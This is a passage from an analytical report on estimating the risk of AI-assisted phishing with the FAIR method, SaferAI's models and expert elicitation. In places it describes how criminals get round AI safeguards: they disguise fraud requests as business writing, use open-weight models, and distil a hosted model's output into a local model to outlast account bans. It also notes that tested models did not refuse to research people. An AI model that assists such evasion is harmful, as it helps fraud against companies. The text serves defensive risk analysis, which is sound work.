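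Control over access to a model depends on where it runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't see the requests or withdraw the model afterwards. The Braunschweig system used open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families. Almost any attacker with moderate technical skills already has access to phishing of that quality.

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use and close accounts. In a 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues found that safeguards did not reliably prevent misuse, and the models never refused to research a person. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may be harder to misuse, but an analyst would still need to know how many criminals give up after a refusal rather than find another way.

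The two kinds of access can also overlap. Czybik and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce example emails for fictitious people and trained a local model on them. The local model could then write emails without any hosted service, so closing the team's account at that point would not have affected the campaign.

An account ban raises the attacker's cost per message. If a new account costs $20, the ban adds two cents per message when the developer closes the account after 1,000 phishing messages, and 40 cents when it closes the account after 50. In the break-even example, tailoring was worth about 14 cents per message, so it would remain profitable under the slower ban but not the faster one. But an attacker who can switch to an open-weight model at three cents per message will do so. Safeguards on hosted models can then deny criminals only the advantage those models have over open ones. The Braunschweig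 team did not measure that advantage in clicks, because it did not send staff a ChatGPT version.

### Misuse that developers detect

Developers of hosted models can see some attackers at work. One criminal, for example, used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations. Such cases show that some criminals have both the intent and the access, but not how common either is.

A count of closed accounts, like a count of blocked emails, rises with better detection as well as with more misuse. A developer that closes 500 accounts for phishing had 1,000 such accounts if it found half of them, and 10,000 if it found one in 20.

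Uneven detection also distorts the picture of what criminals do. Suppose 100 criminals ask openly for help with fraud and 900 disguise their requests as ordinary business writing. If the developer catches 80% of the open requests and 5% of the disguised ones, it finds 80 open requests and 45 disguised ones. Open requests then make up 64% of the detected cases but only 10% of the real ones. Criminals who use open-weight models don't appear in the developer's data at all. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and it is more likely to describe unusual attacks in detail than common ones such as fake invoices.

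A developer could estimate its detection rate by having testers imitate criminals and counting how many it catches, but the estimate would apply only to criminals who behave like the testers. Even a perfect count of misuse would not give the probability of action, because it would leave out attackers who considered a company but never used an AI model. A count of closed accounts also doesn't show which companies the criminals meant to target or whether any message arrived. For FAIR, developers' reports are most useful for choosing which loss scenarios to analyse.

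### Attackers who respond to defences

Some risk analysts object to treating the probability of action as a fixed number that is hard to estimate, as this section has done so far. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised a formula that US authorities used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. FAIR multiplies similar quantities (threat event frequency, susceptibility and loss magnitude), so the objection can also be applied to its estimates of phishing losses.

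1. To multiply threat by vulnerability, an analyst needs a probability of attack that stays the same when the defences change.
2. Intelligent attackers gather information and compare their options before they act.
3. Their choice therefore depends on how vulnerable each target looks and how much they expect to gain from it.
4. Hence a change in the defences can change the probability of attack, and an analyst who keeps the old probability will misjudge what the defences are worth.

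Suppose a company has two payment offices, and a gang sends 1,000 messages a year to whichever office is easier to defraud. Each success costs $50,000. A message succeeds 0.2% of the time at office A and 0.1% of the time at office B, so the gang writes only to A and causes two losses a year, or $100,000. The company then introduces payment checks at A that cut the success rate there to 0.05%. An analyst who assumes that the gang will keep writing to A predicts a yearly loss of $25,000. But the gang moves to B and causes one loss a year, or $50,000. The checks therefore save $50,000 a year, not the predicted $75,000.

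The same analyst can also overestimate the loss. If the company introduces the checks at both offices, the analyst again predicts a loss of $25,000. But the gang may now attack another company instead, in which case the loss is zero.

How serious this objection is for phishing depends mostly on the second premise. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, stress that terrorists actively research different attacks before choosing one. A criminal who emails tens of thousands of organisations in an afternoon does no such research. In Florêncio and Herley's model, mass attackers discover how well defended someone is only by attacking. One company's new payment checks will hardly affect how many of these messages it receives, so a fixed frequency is a reasonable assumption. The objection is much stronger for spear phishing aimed at a company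 that makes large payments, because the attacker has a reason to research the company first. Cheap automated research could move more attackers into that group, but only if they learn something about the defences from it. The profiles at Braunschweig described people's jobs and interests, which reveal little about who has to approve a payment.

In the Open FAIR standard, The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are independent, but it also lists the attacker's expected effort as a driver of probability of action. A stronger defence usually means more effort for the attacker, so under the standard it should reduce the probability of action as well as susceptibility. An analyst can allow for this by estimating the probability of action again for each defence under consideration. The formula still works, but the analyst can no longer take that probability from last year's records.

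SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox instead recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. In the example, the defender would then have foreseen the move to office B.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

A defender can easily predict the attacker's best response only if they know what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), by David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks, still assumes that the attacker chooses the best option, but treats the attacker's preferences and beliefs as uncertain. The defender describes them with probability distributions, draws a possible attacker at random, and works out what that attacker would do against a given defence. After many repetitions, the share of simulated attackers who attack is the probability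 of action for that defence.

A simple version for phishing assumes that an attacker writes to a company if the expected gain from a message exceeds its cost:

chance that a message makes money × gain after cashing out > cost per message

Suppose the analyst thinks the gain could be anywhere from $100 to $100,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. A handmade message costs $4. An AI-written one costs ten cents, including domains and the perceived risk of arrest. Stronger payment checks would cut the chance of making money from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, and attackers know this. For simplicity, both kinds of message are equally convincing.

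| Type of message | Probability of action, current defences | Probability of action, stronger defences |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade, $4 | 13% | 3% |
| AI-written, $0.10 | 67% | 57% |

With handmade messages, an attacker needs a gain of at least $40,000 under the current defences and $80,000 with the stronger payment checks, so the checks deter three quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have sent messages. With AI, the thresholds are only $1,000 and $2,000, and the checks deter about one in seven. In this example, cheap messages raise the probability of action and make it less responsive to defences. The payment checks still halve the success rate of the messages that arrive, but the company loses most of the extra benefit from deterrence.

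The model deals with the objection that the probability of action changes with the defences by recalculating it each time they change. However, the analyst has to supply the attacker's preferences, and the results depend heavily on them. If the gain ranges from $10 to $10,000 instead, the probability of action under the current defences falls from 67% to 33% for AI-written messages and from 13% to zero for handmade ones. A phishing experiment can help estimate the cost per message and, through the click rate, part of the chance of making money, but not the range of gains.

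Attackers often know things that the defender does not, and Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that nobody can produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on such knowledge. This difficulty also applies to this approach. For example, a gang that already controls a supplier's mailbox has a far better chance than one in 10,000. An analyst can include that possibility in the simulation and give it a weight, and the result is then a coherent statement of the analyst's own uncertainty. A company that mistakes it for a measured frequency will have too much confidence in it.

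Better evidence about attackers is occasionally available. *The Underground Economy of Spam* describes data from 16 servers belonging to the operators of Cutwail, a large network of hijacked computers that sent spam. The researchers gained access to the servers in August 2010 and could study the business in detail because the software kept statistics on its own activity. Records like these can narrow the range of costs and gains in a model of the attacker, but they too leave out the targets that the operators considered and did not attack.

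## Loss magnitude: what a successful phishing attack costs

The same stolen password might lead to a few hours of IT work or a lawsuit from a million customers. An analyst using FAIR therefore estimates loss magnitude as a distribution, built up from the kinds of cost the event produces.

### Two outcomes, six forms of loss

The Open Group sorts costs into six forms, which the table applies to two phishing outcomes. In one, a clerk pays a supplier's invoice into a criminal's account. In the other, an intruder uses a stolen password to copy the customer database.

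| Form of loss | Redirected invoice | Stolen customer database | Can the company price it from its own accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Little, unless the company halts payments | Lost sales and idle staff if systems go offline | Mostly |
| Response | Investigators, lawyers, staff time | The same, plus notices and credit monitoring for customers | Yes, after the event |
| Replacement | The stolen payment | Rebuilding affected computers | Yes |
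| Fines and judgments | Rare | Regulators' penalties, customers' lawsuits | No, until the case ends |
| Competitive advantage | Usually none | Possible if a rival obtains the customer list | No |
| Reputation | Usually small | Lost customers, dearer credit | Only in part |

The standard classes fraud losses as replacement, so the stolen payment goes in that category. The company usually still owes the supplier, so it pays twice. Suppose the invoice was for $80,000, the bank recovers $30,000, outside investigators charge $12,000 and staff spend 60 hours on the case at $50 an hour. The primary loss is $80,000 − $30,000 + $12,000 + $3,000 = $65,000. The company can find each of these amounts in its own records.

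Much of the cost of the stolen database is secondary, because it depends on how customers, regulators and others react. They can react only if they learn of the theft, and the database's owner may never notice it, because copying leaves the data unchanged. Invoice fraud rarely stays hidden, because the unpaid supplier will eventually ask for the money. Records of invoice fraud are therefore likely to be more complete than records of data theft.

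Even when a theft is known, its full cost is hard to estimate. If sales fall by 3% in the following year, the accounts show the fall but not how much of it the theft caused. The Open Group also notes that many organisations don't measure their losses at all, and that those that do often count only what is easy to measure, such as staff hours and equipment.

### Reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, mostly from people and businesses in the United States. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyses US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Its figures include the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. The FBI gives only totals, so the FBI means below are total reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

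| Source and category | Cases | Measure | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, business email compromise, 2025 | 24,768 | Mean | $123,000 |
| FBI, phishing and spoofing, 2025 | 191,561 | Mean | $1,100 |
| FBI, business email compromise mentioning AI, 2025 | 135 | Mean | $224,000 |
| Verizon, business email compromise, 2019–2024 | 3,934 | Median | About $55,000 |
| Verizon, all incident types | 24,873 | Median | $83,000 |

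The $1,100 figure for phishing would badly understate the cost of a successful attack on a company. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so a phishing email that led to a redirected invoice would normally appear under business email compromise, and one that led to ransomware under ransomware. The phishing category also includes text messages and calls to private individuals.

Business email compromise matches the invoice scenario better, but not perfectly. The FBI's category includes individuals as well as companies, such as home buyers who send their deposit to someone posing as their lawyer. Verizon's figure covers only insured organisations, and it excludes claims where the loss was smaller than the deductible, so the insurer neither paid anything nor set money aside. An analyst who uses Verizon's figure for magnitude should therefore count only losses at least as large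 as the deductible in the loss event frequency. Otherwise the model will assign a $55,000 loss to many events that cost a few thousand.

The stolen money is only part of the cost. In 2024 it made up 34% of losses in Verizon's business email compromise claims, and 64% of those claims included response and recovery costs. The 34% may be too low, because policies often cap particular kinds of loss, and a loss above the cap appears in the data as the capped amount.

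The study's closest figure for secondary losses is external liability, which covers lawsuits and penalties. It appeared in 6.4% of claims of all types, with a median of about $22,000 and extreme cases above $4.1 million. Lawsuits can take years, so the true share is probably higher. The study does not estimate reputational damage.

The median loss also rose with company size, from about $38,000 for organisations with revenue below $25 million to $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million and $283,000 for larger ones. A small firm that used the overall median of $83,000 would overestimate its typical loss by more than a factor of two.

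Some victims get their money back. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers in 3,900 incidents and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion involved. A city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a criminal's account, but another victim had reported the account a month earlier. The bank had therefore already frozen it, and the city's bank could recall the payment. An analyst shouldn't cut every invoice loss by 58%, though, because the 3,900 incidents include other kinds of fraud and amount to less than a sixth of the number of business email compromise complaints. They probably also over-represent victims who reported quickly.

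### Why a typical loss understates the expected loss

Expected annual loss requires the mean, and cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total.

Suppose 99 out of 100 invoice frauds cost $50,000 each and one costs $10 million. Verizon says business email compromise losses occasionally reach that size. The median loss is $50,000, but the mean is $149,500 because the single large fraud accounts for two thirds of the total. A company that expects one fraud every ten years therefore has an expected annual loss of $14,950, but it would calculate only $5,000 if it used the median.

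A small sample makes the mean very hard to estimate. If an analyst draws 50 frauds at random from this distribution, there is a 61% chance that none of them is large, in which case the sample average is $50,000. One large fraud raises the average to $249,000, and no sample of 50 can produce the true mean.

Verizon's loss data are skewed. Half of all losses exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000 and one in 40 exceeded $5 million. Verizon says the mean is in the seven figures but chose not to publish the exact number, partly to stop it from spreading on social media. The median better describes a typical claim, but a FAIR analyst needs the mean to estimate expected loss.

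The usual shortcut is to fit a log-normal distribution to the published percentiles. A log-normal curve through Verizon's median and its top 10% mark has a mean of about $480,000, and one through the median and the top 2.5% mark has a mean of about $740,000. The actual mean is at least $1 million, so both curves substantially underestimate the expected loss.

Some of the losses in that tail don't belong in a phishing estimate. Verizon's data include about 600 claims from attacks on or failures in widely used software, and the worst 2.5% of these cost more than $100 million each. Those 15 or so claims add at least $60,000 to the mean of the whole dataset. An analyst estimating the loss from a redirected invoice should exclude them, but should still allow for rare, unusually large losses from invoice fraud.

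IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global mean of $4.99 million per breach, 60 times Verizon's median. Both figures could be right, because they are different statistics and cover different incidents. But an analyst who entered $4.99 million as the "most likely" loss in a simulation would greatly exaggerate the risk.

### Surveys, complaints and claims

Heavy tails cause even more trouble when the data come from a survey, as Florêncio and Herley explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and scale up the answers to a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

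A representative sample doesn't solve this, because losses are concentrated in so few people that the sample may contain only one or two victims with large losses. Nobody checks the answers either, and errors don't cancel out because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero. A single false or mistaken answer can therefore dominate the total.

This objection applies only partly to insurance claims. Insurers have a financial reason to check each loss, and Verizon describes the claims without scaling them up to the whole economy. With almost 25,000 losses in the overall distribution, one false claim can hardly move the median. But the distribution still has a heavy tail, so a few genuine claims can dominate the mean. Policy limits also cut off some of the largest losses. Only about 0.7% of claims reached the limit, but they matter most for the mean.

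The FBI's loss totals fall between survey estimates and claims data. Victims report their own losses, and FBI analysts review the complaints and adjust amounts where they think it appropriate. The FBI doesn't extrapolate from these complaints to a whole population, so a false $50,000 complaint adds $50,000 to the total, rather than the $10 billion it could add to a survey estimate.

A larger problem is that many victims never file a complaint. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, FBI officials cited an IBM finding that only 40% of ransomware victims contacted law enforcement last year, down from 53% in 2024. Missing complaints make the FBI's total too low, but they can also make its mean too high if victims with large losses report more often. Suppose 100 companies lose $10,000 each and ten lose $500,000 each. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second report the loss, the FBI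 receives 18 complaints totaling $4.1 million, with a mean of about $228,000. The actual losses total $6 million, with a mean of about $55,000.

Trends also depend on who is in the data. In Verizon's breach investigations, the median ransom payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Barnes & Thornburg cites a study by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, in which the median more than tripled in 2025 to about $60,000. A company estimating the cost of an extortion attempt over its stolen database could conclude that ransoms were rising or falling, depending on which source it used.

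### Does AI make each loss larger?

The Open Group separates an attacker's ability to get in from "threat competence", the ability to do damage afterwards, which affects loss magnitude. AI could increase attackers' competence, or change whom they attack and how much they demand.

The most direct evidence comes from FBI data on business email compromise. Complaints that mention AI have a mean loss of $224,000, which is 1.8 times the mean for all business email compromise complaints. But there are only 135 of them, so two losses of $7 million each would be enough to account for the whole difference. The FBI also counts a case as AI-related when the complaint mentions AI, which depends largely on whether the victim noticed it. A cloned voice on the phone is more noticeable than a well-written email, and criminals may reserve methods like voice cloning for large payments.

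The FBI's AI label misses most AI use. It covers 0.5% of business email compromise complaints, but Hao and colleagues estimated that models wrote 14% of such emails by April 2025. If the same share applied to successful frauds, there would have been about 3,500 AI-assisted cases rather than 135. An analyst who used the FBI's ratio of 1.8 as the uplift from AI would be comparing a small, unusual group of victims with everyone else, including many who faced AI without knowing it.

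Overall loss data show little sign that AI has made each fraud more expensive. The FBI's mean loss for business email compromise fell from $137,000 in 2023 to $129,000 in 2024 and $123,000 in 2025. In Verizon's claims, the median loss for this kind of fraud stayed at around $55,000 from 2019 to 2024, which is a fall after inflation, while the median for all types of incident rose by 80%. These data mostly predate the strongest current models, so they can't rule out a later rise.

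A stable or falling average can also hide a change in who gets attacked. Suppose criminals defraud ten large companies of $280,000 each. AI then makes small firms worth attacking, and criminals also defraud 30 of them of $40,000 each. The mean loss falls from $280,000 to $100,000, although the total rises from $2.8 million to $4 million and no company's loss has shrunk. For each small firm, AI has raised the frequency of loss but has not changed its magnitude. AI that helped criminals find richer targets would raise the average.

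Larger requests would raise magnitude more directly, but they can also lower susceptibility. Suppose a request for $20,000 succeeds 2% of the time, while a request for $200,000 needs a second approval and succeeds 0.5% of the time. Although the request is ten times larger, the expected loss per request rises only 2.5 times, from $400 to $1,000. In invoice fraud, the size of the company's real invoices also limits how much a criminal can redirect at once.

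Speed might matter more, because banks would freeze less stolen money if criminals used AI to move it sooner. On a $100,000 theft, a fall in the frozen share from 58% to 29% would raise the net loss from $42,000 to $71,000. In the database scenario, a faster intruder could copy more records before the company reacts. Verizon's breach report found that the median attacker who used AI did so for 15 techniques. Most AI-assisted malware used well-known methods, though, and the report doesn't estimate how much AI adds to the cost of an attack.

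Some losses have grown sharply for reasons other than AI. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) from Chubb, a large insurer, uses "severity" to mean the average cost per claim. According to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026), severity for US businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, but stayed stable for small and medium-sized businesses. Chubb's explanations include more expensive business interruption and litigation, so an analyst who attributed the whole increase to AI phishing would overstate its effect.

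On this evidence, a magnitude uplift of 1.0 is a reasonable starting point for invoice fraud, and higher values can be used to test how much the loss estimate depends on that assumption. Click experiments can't narrow the range because they count every click equally, whether the person who clicked could approve a million-dollar payment or had no access to money.

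## Expert judgement in place of missing data

There is no record of how many criminals would send phishing messages to a company if each message cost three cents. FAIR still requires an estimate, so an analyst asks experts and enters their answers as ranges. The forecast then depends on how well the experts judge their own uncertainty.

### Calibrated estimates

An analyst is calibrated if the ranges she is 90% sure of contain the true value about 90% of the time. Most people's ranges are too narrow at first. Analysts can practise on questions with known answers, such as the length of a river, and compare how often they were right with how often they expected to be.

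One common exercise uses an imaginary bet to test an analyst's confidence in her estimate. Suppose she says she is 90% sure that a company receives between 200 and 2,000 phishing messages a year. She can win $1,000 either if the true number lies in that range or if she spins a wheel that gives her a 90% chance of winning. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 90% sure and should widen the range. If she would rather bet on the range, it is wider than it needs to be.

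A short test is a weak check of calibration. Over 20 questions, a calibrated person has a 96% chance of being right at least 16 times, but someone whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 24% chance of reaching that score. Calibration alone also doesn't make an estimate useful, because an analyst could be right nine times out of ten with ranges too wide to change any decision.

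Real forecasts of cyber losses are hard to score because the losses are rare. Suppose one analyst gives a company a 5% chance of a serious loss each year and another says 10%. Ten years without a loss would have a probability of 60% under the first forecast and 35% under the second, so that record would be only weak evidence about which forecast is better. Scoring the same analysts on a hundred companies would be quicker if all the companies recorded their losses in the same way.

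Click rates are an exception, because a company can check its analysts' estimates. It can ask them for a range and run a phishing test the following week. Estimating click rates well doesn't show that an analyst can estimate how many criminals will attack, since she gets regular feedback on click rates and almost none on the number of attackers.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured questioning of experts, with calibration and explicit uncertainty. Commercial examples don't always show that uncertainty. SAFE, a company that sells cyber-risk software, gives a FAIR-style example in which criminals use phishing to steal data from a US retailer with $50 billion in revenue. The threat event frequency is 0.8 a year and susceptibility is 40%, so the retailer should expect 0.32 loss events a year, or a 27% chance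 of at least one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are hard to check. A retailer of that size must receive far more than one phishing message a year, so a threat event here has to be something much rarer than a delivered message, and a click rate can't be used in place of the 40%. The 40% comes partly from proprietary data and models. The example lists controls with 60% capability that cover 80% of the retailer's assets, and if they simply stopped 60% of attacks on those assets, 52% of attacks would get through, not 40%. Software like this still relies on somebody's judgement, but outsiders can't see where it was used.

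### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to put expert judgement about AI and cybercrime into numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its method. For each type of attack, they multiply four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

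| SaferAI factor | FAIR counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Part of threat event frequency | Counts everyone who carries out this type of attack |
| Attempts per attacker per year | Part of threat event frequency | Covers attempts on all victims |
| Chance of success | Susceptibility | Averages over many targets of one type |
| Damage per successful attack | Loss magnitude | Averages over many victims |

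The first two factors don't correspond to contact frequency and probability of action. A criminal who looks at a company and moves on makes no attempt, so this model doesn't include him either.

The bigger difference is that SaferAI adds up the damage to all victims, whereas FAIR estimates the loss to one organisation. If an attack type causes $100 million of damage a year and 500,000 companies are equally likely targets, each company's expected annual loss is $200. Real companies are not equally likely targets, and the model doesn't estimate how attacks are distributed among them. A company could more easily use the model's estimate of the uplift in damage, but that would be misleading if AI changes which companies criminals target.

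What counts as an attempt also varies between scenarios. In SaferAI's model of a criminal who phishes for passwords and sells them, an attack on a target can begin only once the target clicks. In that model, a click rate would therefore inform the estimate of attack frequency, not the chance of success.

SaferAI built nine such models, with attackers ranging from an amateur who diverts invoices to a state that steals weapons designs. It first estimated each factor assuming attackers get no meaningful help from AI. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

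An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used expert estimates for a phishing scenario in which a crime group targets a large US company in the S&P 500 index. It divided the scenario into six components. Three were quantities: the number of groups, their attempts per year and the damage per attack. The other three were probabilities. The experts had to estimate the probability of the malware step assuming that the spear phishing had already worked, which avoids the error of combining rates for different groups of victims.

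For the nine new models, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them took part. They worked on only one scenario, in which a group of about ten criminals exploits flaws in the web applications of small and medium-sized companies, steals their data, encrypts their systems and demands a ransom. For each factor and each benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level, instead of requiring a 90% range as The Open Group does, is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The experts then met online to discuss their reasons and gave a second, final set of estimates.

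With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts instead. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and asked it for estimates in each role. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

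### Where the ransomware numbers come from

SaferAI's most likely values for the ransomware scenario without AI are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage. Their product is $102 million a year across all victims. Each factor depends on a series of smaller judgements.

To count the groups, the researchers assumed there were 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those both encrypted and stole data, and used 29% as the share that got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Some of the reports they consulted found data theft in 83–96% of ransomware cases. Data theft isn't quite the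 same as stealing and encrypting, but replacing the second 40% with 83% would give 19 groups and almost double the estimated total damage.

The number of attempts is even harder to find, because criminals and victims rarely publish failures. The researchers made three estimates:

- A group of ten with limited working hours could manage about 150 attempts a year.
- Past cases suggested three or four successes per person per year. At an assumed success rate of about 10%, that meant about 350 attempts for the group.
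- A group that needed one paid ransom a month would have to make about 400 attempts, if 10% succeeded and 30% of those victims paid.

They settled on 200. The second estimate has two problems. Most of the past cases count successes per affiliate, and the model elsewhere defines an affiliate as the whole group. If three or four successes a year is the rate for the whole group, the group makes about 35 attempts instead of 350. The calculation is also circular, because it divides observed successes by a guessed success rate to get attempts, and the model then multiplies attempts by a success rate to get back to successes. For the baseline, estimating successes directly would be simpler, as The Open Group's advice to start high in the tree implies.

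The 6.4% is the product of the success rates for nine steps, which range from 50% for running malicious code to about 90% for collecting the data. Each rate assumes that the attacker has completed the previous step. Lowering all nine rates by a tenth would cut the product to 2.5%, and raising them all by a tenth would increase it to 15%. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so a bias that affects every step is a greater danger. Experts might, for example, tend to imagine well-run attacks.

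The researchers compared the result with outside data. Their inputs imply that these ten groups collect about $20 million in ransoms a year. If every ransomware criminal earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis counted for 2024. This comparison makes a hundredfold error in total ransoms less likely, but it can't confirm the individual inputs, because a number of attempts that is three times too high and a success rate that is three times too low would give the same total.

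### What AI adds in the ransomware model

SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The table gives their most likely value for each factor. "Late 2025" refers to the best benchmark scores that SaferAI found in October 2025. "Hardest tasks" refers to an AI model that could solve the hardest tasks in SaferAI's selection. The chance of success is the product of the most likely values for the nine steps.

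| Factor | Without AI | Late 2025 AI | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |

The baseline summary gives a ransom of $165,000 because it averages in the 70% of victims who pay nothing. Among victims who pay, the ransom rises with AI from $550,000 to $627,000, or 14%. An analyst who compared $165,000 with $627,000 would wrongly conclude that AI nearly quadruples ransoms.

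Multiplying the factors in each column gives about $104 million a year without AI, $258 million with late-2025 AI and $590 million with the strongest AI. SaferAI's simulations, which draw each factor from its whole range, give lower most likely totals for the two AI cases, $103 million and $196 million. When the ranges are lopsided, multiplying the most likely values of the factors can give a result far from the most likely total. Someone who compared the simulated $103 million with the multiplied baseline of $102 million would find almost no uplift, although the individual factors suggest an increase of about 2.5 times.

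The ranges are also very wide. With late-2025 AI, the simulated total has a 5% chance of falling below $9 million and a 5% chance of exceeding $1.7 billion, about a 200-fold spread.

The nine human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities, with the simulated estimates differing from the human ones by 6% on average and at most 15%. Simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

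The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. AI can multiply a 60% chance of success by at most 1.67, but it could multiply the number of attackers by two or by fifty. A click rate is also a probability, so a phishing experiment measures the kind of factor on which experts already agree most.

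SaferAI checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they perhaps should if they know that colleagues disagree. The correlation between distance and width varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. These checks test only consistency, and all nine experts could agree and still be wrong. SaferAI has not yet validated its models against records of real incidents.

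### The amateur phishing scenario

Of the nine scenarios, the one closest to business email compromise has the largest uplift with late-2025 AI. In it, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 researches a small or medium-sized organisation, gets in by phishing, and alters a legitimate invoice from the victim's inbox so that the payment goes to his account.

The simulated experts' explanation for the large uplift is plausible. They wrote that existing models can help an amateur collect information about people and write personal emails, which agrees with what Czybik and colleagues demonstrated. This scenario also has one of the largest increases in the number of attacks in the model. But the size of the uplift comes entirely from the simulated experts, whose opinions are not independent because all five are profiles of the same language model. If the errors of any two profiles have a correlation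 of 0.8, averaging all five reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent experts would.

The benchmarks are a further weakness because neither Cybench nor BountyBench includes any social engineering, the deception of people to get information or access. SaferAI acknowledges this and assumes that general ability on the tests is still informative about the other steps.

The benchmark scores are also old. SaferAI based its late-2025 case on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic gave it, and on an OpenAI agent that found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, models have since become much better at attacking software. For the hacking steps, the "hardest tasks" case is therefore probably a better guide to current models than the late-2025 case. The implications of the newer scores for phishing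 are much less clear.

Some results from the other scenarios should make an analyst cautious about the simulated experts in general. They sometimes expected less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had told them that it could also solve all the easier ones. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI lowered the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers, but SaferAI attributes the decrease partly to the ranges.

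The second cause can arise even if an estimator sees no effect from AI. For quantities, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6. For example, a baseline damage estimate with a minimum of zero, a most likely value of $100,000 and a maximum of $2 million has a mean of $400,000. If the simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but gives a range from $50,000 to $300,000, the mean falls by more than two thirds, to $125,000, only because the estimator expressed less uncertainty.

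SaferAI advises against using its figures directly for decisions without further validation, and considers them more useful for comparing and ranking risks. Even the ranking is somewhat doubtful for the phishing scenario, because nobody has checked its simulated estimates against human ones. An analyst could reasonably use the scenario's list of factors that AI might change, but the multiplier is too weakly supported to put into a company's forecast.

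### Updating an estimate with new evidence

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, instead want to help developers and governments decide when an AI model creates an unacceptable cyber risk. Most of the company frameworks they compared define this threshold by what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, but Meta's refers to outcomes, including large-scale fraud. Jackson and colleagues argue that a threshold should be quantitative and draw on evidence about attackers and harm as well as tests of the model.

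Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this, as SaferAI does. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on those that lead to it. An analyst can use new evidence about one quantity to update the probabilities for the others. Their case study applies the idea to phishing and considers how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice and study of targets, the attackers' infrastructure and the volume of attacks, along with the countermeasures that AI makes possible. This covers more of the frequency branch than a click experiment does. They offer the case study as an illustration of how to turn such observations into measurable variables, and they don't propose a definitive threshold.

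A small invented example shows what such a network can do. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model doubles the click rate and a 70% chance that it has no effect. The expected uplift is 1.3. A trial with volunteers would give a positive result 80% of the time if the effect is real and 20% of the time if it is not. If the trial is positive, the probability of a real effect rises to

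0.30 × 0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 63%

and the expected uplift rises to 1.63.

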